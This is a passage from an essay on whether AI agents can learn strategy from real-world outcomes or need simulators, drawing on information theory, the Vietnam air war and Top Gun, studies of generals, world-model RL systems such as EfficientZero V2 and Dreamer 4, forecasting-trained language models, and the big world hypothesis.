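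Failures are the largest gap in the historical record. We know what happened to Narváez's men mainly because one of the four survivors, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, wrote a book. Suppose a bold plan succeeds one time in five, and that accounts survive of 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. For every 100 attempts, a reader would find accounts of 18 successes and eight failures, so the plan would appear to succeed 69% of the time. Reading more accounts selected in the same way would make the reader more confident in that figure without correcting it.

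It is hard to test how much strategic skill a model has gained from the historical record, because the training text of leading models also includes the outcomes. A model that advises Atahualpa to stay in his camp may be repeating what it learned about his capture at Cajamarca. Models trained only on text from before a certain date avoid this problem for later events. Economists at the University of Zurich and their colleagues have built the Ranke-4B family of such models, the earliest of which was trained on nothing written after 1913. But they built it to explore how people of the time saw the world, not to test the models' judgement.

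The closest thing to a test of judgement comes from finance. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text up to a different year, and used them to predict stock returns from the news. Trading on these predictions did about as well as trading on those of a much larger model trained on later text. So a model trained only on earlier text can make useful predictions. But the researchers also fitted the predictions to past returns, and stock markets, unlike wars and treaties, supply results every day.

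A harder test could ask a model whose training data stops at 1913 how a war between the European powers would go. In the 1890s Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, had correctly predicted in print that modern rifles and trenches would make attacks ruinous and turn the next great war into a long stalemate. But far more of the period's military writing favoured the attack, and a model that learned from all of it would probably do the same. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 hadn't settled the matter. Entrenched troops had inflicted terrible losses on attacking infantry, but many European officers concluded that determined men could still take trenches, because the Japanese had attacked and won.

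## Whether real outcomes can teach as well as a simulator

The European officers who misread the Russo-Japanese War knew that Japan had won, but they couldn't tell from the result whether it had won because of its infantry attacks or in spite of them. A simulator would have let them rerun the war without the attacks. A strategist who has only real outcomes gets a single result, often years late, and has to learn as much from it as possible.

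### One bit at the end of a war

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A win or a loss therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the result was easy to guess. If p is the chance of winning, the average information in the result is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, so a great power that defeats a tiny neighbour learns almost nothing about its strategy from winning.

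In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used this limit to compare two ways of training language models. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the actual one. A token carries at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that about 3 of them are still new to the model for most of its training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a maths problem before it receives one bit of information, telling it whether its answer was right. For a software task that takes a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that the model writes about a million tokens. On tasks that long, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

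The main problem with learning from wars is how long each result takes to arrive. Each of AlphaZero's chess games had three possible results, so its 44 million games provided at most about 70 million bits, all within nine hours. A state that fought one five-year war after another would need 220 million years to see as many results. Ord quotes Steve Newman, who makes a similar point about training AI on month-long projects, saying that a single bit each month is "a slow way to make progress."

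Luck reduces the information further. Suppose a war plan wins either 50% or 60% of the time, and its planners think the two are equally likely. One war then provides about 0.007 bits of information about which rate is correct. The planners would need to see about 190 wars to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

These figures make learning from outcomes look worse than it is. Ord points out that a score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a plan worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment usually isn't.

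A general also sees much more of a war than its result. During a campaign, he finds out how the enemy responded to a feint, how long it took to repair a bridge and which ally arrived late. These observations carry far more than one bit, and a general who predicts them can learn from every wrong prediction, much as a language model learns from every token. But he can't observe how much each event contributed to victory or defeat. Real events therefore provide plenty of information about how a war works, but very little about which strategy is best.

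### Mock combat and real combat over Vietnam

The American air war over North Vietnam comes close to a direct comparison between the two kinds of feedback. The US Navy and the US Air Force flew versions of the same fighter, the F-4 Phantom, against the same enemy. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that American aircraft shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiG fighters between 1965 and 1968, and that 55 American aircraft were lost. That is a kill ratio of 2.1 to 1, compared with the 13.9 to 1 the Air Force achieved in the last part of the Korean War.

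The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968, and the Navy and Air Force used the pause differently. A Navy investigation found that F-4 crews had too little training in air combat, so the Navy set up a school of mock combat, known as Top Gun. Its first class graduated in April 1969. Combat veterans taught there, and students fought aircraft similar to MiGs in size and performance. By mid-1972 more than 200 aviators had taken the course and returned to the fleet. The Air Force decided that its problems were mainly technical and worked on guns, missiles and radar warning. For safety, it still restricted manoeuvres in training and had pilots practise against their own type of aircraft.

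Heavy air fighting resumed in 1972.

| Period | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause, from October 1967 | 9 MiGs for 6 losses (1.5 to 1) | 27 MiGs for 24 losses (1.1 to 1) |
| January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 MiGs for 2 losses (12 to 1) | 48 MiGs for 24 losses (2 to 1) |

The Navy figures in the first row run to October 1968 and the Air Force figures only to March. The Air Force ratio over the whole 1965–68 campaign was 2.3 to 1, so by that measure its performance got slightly worse.

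These numbers are weaker evidence for artificial practice than they appear, because they are small. If the Navy's true chance of winning a fight had stayed the same, luck would still have produced an improvement this large about 2% of the time. That calculation also assumes the fights were independent, and they weren't. On 10 May 1972 alone, Navy pilots shot down eight MiGs without a loss. Results also tend to improve after an unusually bad run, and a bad run prompted the Navy's investigation. By July 1966, before the school existed, Navy pilots had already shot down nine MiG-17s for three losses.

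William Sayers, a former US military analyst, argues in HistoryNet (2018) that the main difference between the services was geography. Navy aircraft came in from the sea, where ships with good radar could warn them about MiGs. Air Force aircraft mostly came overland from Thailand, in view of enemy radar and with little warning of their own. In about 81% of American air combat losses, the crew noticed the attack too late or not at all, and dogfighting practice doesn't help a pilot who never sees the enemy. In August 1972 the Air Force opened a control centre that combined radar and intercepted radio messages to warn its crews. From then on, the Air Force shot down 26 MiGs and lost six aircraft.

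The Navy also had better missiles. Its newest heat-seeking missile scored 23 kills in 50 firings, according to Angevine, while the Air Force's scored four in 31 attempts.

The comparison is also less useful for judging real-world feedback because the Air Force, which may have relied on combat to teach its pilots, kept sending the experienced ones home. Under its policy, nobody had to serve a second tour until everyone had served one. In 1965 its average fighter pilot had more than 500 hours in his type of aircraft, but by June 1968 those facing MiGs had about 240. Navy pilots usually returned for several cruises, so besides having more artificial practice, they probably had more real experience.

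Training probably still made a substantial difference. In interviews after the war, Air Force F-4 crews said the Navy had done better mainly because of its training programme. Navy pilots returning from a second combat tour said fighting MiGs was like Top Gun against weaker opponents. But the jump in the kill ratio to 12 to 1 is too large to credit to the school alone.

The timing of pilots' deaths may be the most useful evidence for artificial practice. Research had found that most combat losses happened during a pilot's first ten missions. In 1975 the Air Force started Red Flag, a series of large exercises meant to give pilots the equivalent of those ten missions without the deaths. Weaker pilots dying early could explain some of the pattern, since the survivors would look better even if they had learned nothing. Even so, a simulator is most valuable when a learner makes the most mistakes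 and real mistakes are fatal.

Artificial tests also misled both services. Prewar tests had predicted a 71% hit rate for the radar-guided Sparrow missile, but fewer than 9% of those fired in 1965–68 scored a kill. The testers had mostly used drones that flew high and didn't manoeuvre, and they had blamed failures on poor maintenance. In effect, they had built a simulator with the wrong rules, and pilots found out only in combat. Top Gun worked better partly because its instructors had learned the enemy's methods from real fights. They used the knowledge gained in a few hundred deadly encounters to train pilots in thousands of safe ones.

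### Whether experience makes better generals

A dogfight lasts minutes and has a clear winner. Commanding an army is closer to strategy, and historical battles provide some evidence about whether commanders improve with experience.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises his 1979 statistical study of Napoleon and his contemporaries, which found that both the individual commander and the circumstances of the time explained a significant share of military success. *Land Battles, Generals, and Armies*, a larger study from 1980, compared the opposing sides in 300 battles and found that generals with more years of experience and longer runs of victories were more likely to win.

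Generals who learn from real battles should win more often as they gain experience, but the same pattern could appear even if they learned nothing. Governments dismiss generals who lose, and some of those generals die, so the ones who last long enough to become experienced were probably better from the start. A strong army can also explain why a run of victories would predict the next one, though luck can't. Napoleon's marshals had long records of success partly because they commanded French troops.

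A fairer test would compare the same generals' early and later battles against opponents of similar strength. Even then, armies, weapons and enemies would change from one battle to the next.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that having more troops remained crucial throughout, despite changes in technology. Skill could still decide many battles, but when troop numbers matter that much, victory is a noisy measure of a general's decisions. A commander who wins with twice as many men may learn the wrong lesson.

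### Practice inside a learned model

AI researchers can get much more out of a small amount of real experience by training a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, and letting the agent practise inside it.

1. The agent acts in the real environment and records what it saw, what it did and what happened.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the next situation and any reward.
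3. The agent tries out many sequences of actions inside the network's predictions and learns which ones lead to high rewards.
4. The agent returns to the real environment, where its new experience exposes mistakes in the model.

This partly avoids the one-bit limit. The model learns from everything the agent observes, not only from the final score, and a single real episode can seed thousands of imagined ones.

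*EfficientZero V2* (2024) applies the idea to video games and robot control tasks. Like AlphaZero, the program searches through possible moves before it acts, but it has to learn the rules of its world rather than being given them. It samples a limited number of possible actions and searches mainly the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old recordings with its improved model to learn what it missed earlier. With only 50,000 to 200,000 real interactions, it did much better than DreamerV3, a leading general-purpose program, across several kinds of task.

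On one standard set of Atari games, the program gets 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. Researchers rate the result by how far it rises above random play, compared with a human player:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

EfficientZero V2 had a median rating of 1.29 across the games and a mean of 2.43, according to the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency. If random play scores 100 and the human scores 1,100, a program with a rating of 1.29 scores 1,390. So two hours of real experience was enough to beat the human benchmark on a typical game, whereas AlphaStar needed thousands of years of play for StarCraft. But EfficientZero V2 still did badly on some games where rewards are rare and take long exploration to find, and these are the games that most resemble strategy.

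Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, went further by learning without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. It learned a simulator of the game from the recordings and then practised inside that simulator. When the researchers tested it in the real game, it found diamonds, which takes thousands of correct steps, in under 1% of attempts. No earlier program had done this from recordings alone, and an earlier approach that did worse had used 100 times as much data.

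Trained on all 2,500 hours of video but only 100 hours of players' recorded keystrokes and mouse movements, the model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This is encouraging for strategy, because outsiders can often see what a government or company did but not how it decided.

A strategic equivalent of the 2,500 hours of Minecraft recordings is harder to find. Minecraft has the same rules every time, and the recordings showed people carrying out most of the steps towards a diamond. The researchers also had labels marking when a player achieved something useful, and used these labels as rewards. There is no comparable archive of wars in which people repeatedly tried similar things under the same rules.

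Byrnes objects to counting only the real interactions. If AlphaZero had learned the rules of chess from 100 real games and played its other 40 million inside its own model of the game, he would still want to know about the 40 million. This is a good objection to using world models as evidence that machines learn as efficiently as people, because people don't spend most of their time in imagined practice. It matters less for the practical version of the simulator objection, which is about how long real trials take and who bears the losses, because imagined failures hurt nobody and a computer can run through them quickly.

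A learned model also has to stay accurate for as long as the plan lasts. Errors build up like the dead ends in Barak and Edelman's long plans. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right and any mistake spoils the rest, a 500-step plan has less than a 1% chance of being right throughout. Planning in larger steps, as people do, partly avoids this. EfficientZero V2 is a clear counterexample to Rich Sutton's claim in the interview with Sequoia Capital that there were no examples of an AI learning a model and then planning with it. Khurram Javed's narrower claim that AI hasn't yet done this with abstractions it discovered for itself holds up better.

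### Learning from forecasts and live use

Forecasting is a way to train AI on real political and economic events without letting it control them. For example, a model might estimate the probability that two countries will sign a treaty by June. Once June has passed, anyone can check whether they did. A common way to score the forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the model gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

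In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on resolved prediction-market questions, along with news headlines. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, and its probabilities were better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In a simulation, betting on its forecasts returned more than 10%.

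The method avoids most of the delay because the events have already happened. A model that hasn't seen an outcome can forecast it and be scored within seconds, even if the outcome took a year to occur, so historical outcomes offer some of a simulator's speed.

But each question still carries at most one bit, so ten thousand questions provide at most 10,000 bits, far too few to teach a model how politics works. The training presumably helps by improving how the model uses what it already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. For example, the model may learn to give lower probabilities to dramatic events.

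A forecaster also doesn't choose what happens, and a resolved question, like a history of the Vietnam War, doesn't show what would have followed from a different choice. A model could therefore become excellent at predicting wars and still be poor at comparing ways to fight them. Researchers can compare what followed different choices when there are hundreds of similar decisions, such as central banks' changes to interest rates. But central banks change rates in response to economic conditions that also affect what happens next, so these comparisons can mislead too.

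Agents that learn from live use see the results of their own actions. Javed's example in the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital was the coding tool Cursor, which retrained two of its models on data from many users. One of them, Tab, suggests the next piece of code, and the user accepts or ignores it. Cursor reported in September 2025 that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that after training on users' responses it made 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate.

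Training on real-world feedback without a simulator works for code completion, where results arrive in seconds and a bad suggestion does almost no harm. In both respects, code completion is more like AlphaZero's chess than like running a country.

Learning from a single stream of experience is much harder. Most language models stop learning once developers release them, because training on one new example at a time damages abilities they already have, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Cursor avoided this problem by combining data from many users into large batches, but a head of government can't do that with one crisis.

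Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". His approach gives every connection in a network its own learning speed, so that most connections hardly change when something new comes in. It also keeps adding new units with random connections, so that the network doesn't run out of variety to build on. Javed cautions that existing models would have to be trained from scratch with these methods. Sutton and Javed have not yet made this work, but hope to over the next couple of years.

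### Rare events, late results and opponents who adapt

All these methods learn best from frequent events, but the most important strategic outcomes are rare, and a long period without a disaster is very weak evidence that a policy is safe. Two nuclear-armed rivals have faced each other since 1949 without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for those 77 years would still have been 46%. At 3.8% a year, it would have been about one in 20. We therefore can't use real outcomes to distinguish a fairly safe policy from one that would probably lead to disaster within a century.

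Self-driving cars show how a learned simulator can help with rare events. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, according to the LessWrong essay, and the company trains its system on billions more in a world model that generates realistic camera and laser data. Rare accidents follow the same physics as ordinary driving, so a model trained on ordinary driving can generate believable ones. It's much less clear that a model of ordinary diplomacy could generate a believable nuclear crisis, since leaders under such pressure may act as they never have before.

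Delay is a problem even when wins and losses are easy to count. American pilots first fought MiGs in April 1965, and both services saw within months that something was wrong. The Navy did its full investigation in 1968, and its school graduated its first class in 1969. Nobody could test the graduates in heavy fighting until 1972, so it took seven years from the first fights to find out whether one change in training had worked.

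The North Vietnamese were learning too. In early 1967 their pilots challenged American fighters directly, and between January and July, Air Force fighters on air-to-air missions shot down 29 MiGs and lost two aircraft, according to HistoryNet. The North Vietnamese withdrew, retrained and came back in August with new tactics. Ground radar guided a MiG-21 to a position behind an American formation, where it made one pass at supersonic speed, fired a missile and escaped. American losses rose sharply. After their disastrous losses on 10 May 1972, the North Vietnamese returned to these ambushes within weeks, and in June they shot down five Air Force fighters on air-to-air missions and lost two of their own.

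This is one of the best examples of people learning strategy from real outcomes, and they did it in weeks or months. Their losses were heavy enough to show that the old method had failed, and they knew enough about radar, speed and American formations to work out a better one. They didn't need the 190 battles it would take to choose between two plans of almost equal merit. A few results can be enough for a learner who already understands the situation well.

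The Air Force, by contrast, succeeded in early 1967, which gave its leaders no reason to change their training. It began to send out Phantoms carrying bombs, which they could jettison if they had to fight. These Phantoms gave poor protection against the enemy's new ambushes. The earlier victories were real, but they were evidence about tactics the enemy had since abandoned.

A simulator has the same weakness if its designers program the enemy to behave as before. Self-play avoids this within a game because the opponent improves along with the learner, but both can use only the tactics that the simulator allows. If an air combat simulator left out ground radar, an agent trained in it would never invent the supersonic ambush. Real opponents can use tactics that a simulator leaves out, so they are better to learn from than any simulator, but also much more dangerous.

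### A thousand copies in a big world

Digital agents may be able to make up for slow feedback by running many copies at once, as in the earlier example of a thousand copies that share the lessons of a thousand negotiations. People can also pool experience, as Top Gun's instructors did, but they have to put it into words and teach it. Copies of an agent can directly combine what they have learned, as Cursor's retraining did with thousands of users' responses.

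Pooling works best when the outcomes are independent. If a recession starts, all thousand negotiations go worse than expected, and the copies have really learned about one recession. When every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the number of independent outcomes that n copies are worth is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A thousand copies with a correlation of only 0.1 provide about as much information as 10 independent cases. A million copies would provide hardly any more, because the equivalent number of independent cases can never exceed 1/ρ. Copies help much more with details that differ from one case to the next, such as how a particular supplier reacts to a deadline, than with what the cases share. In strategy, the shared part, such as the state of the economy or the intentions of a single powerful rival, often matters most.

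Opponents can also pool their experience. Someone who finds a way to trick one copy can use it on all the others until their developer fixes the flaw, whereas the same trick wouldn't work on all of a thousand human negotiators, because their habits differ.

It is also unclear how well skill at many small tasks carries over to a large one. Ord notes that reinforcement learning tends to produce deep skill in a narrow area. When DeepMind trained programs on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord suggests that such training improves little beyond what developers target, possibly because each outcome contains so little information. A thousand sales negotiations might then make an agent superb at sales but no better at ending a war. Skills should transfer better in agents that start from a broadly trained language model than they did in the Atari programs, but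 nobody has shown that they can transfer that far.

Javed objects to pooling for a different reason, which is that an update based on 100,000 users teaches a model what they have in common, while each user wants it to learn something specific. He told Sequoia Capital that he doesn't "want to fight with 100,000 other people" over what the model learns. The same would apply to an adviser to a small country's government, who needs to understand that country's parties and neighbours rather than the average across all countries.

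Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Their simplest argument is that the world contains many other agents. To fully predict a dozen equally complex rivals, a mind would have to be much more complex than any of them, and they would be trying to predict it too. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on the agent's situation, so the agent has to keep learning as its situation changes.

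A larger computer doesn't obviously solve this. Earlier mathematical versions of the idea gave the agent a fixed limit, such as a maximum amount of memory, so a bigger agent seemed able to escape the problem. *The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper, instead studies an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. Such an agent is limited whatever its capacity.

If the hypothesis is right, neither a simulator nor a fixed collection of pooled experience could fully prepare an agent for strategy, because both would leave out most of the world and gradually go out of date. They could still be useful. Top Gun left out nearly everything about the war except what its students most needed to practise, and many of its graduates did well. Pooled experience could similarly teach an agent what negotiations usually have in common, so it would need only a few real encounters to learn how a particular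 rival differs.

The hypothesis applies to human strategists too. No president fully understands even one foreign government, and those who succeed do so against rivals with the same limits. An AI strategist would likewise need only to learn about its own part of the world faster than its opponents. In business, where results come often and most mistakes are survivable, real outcomes might be enough to teach it that quickly. In a war between great powers, even a very fast learner could run out of chances before it had learned enough.
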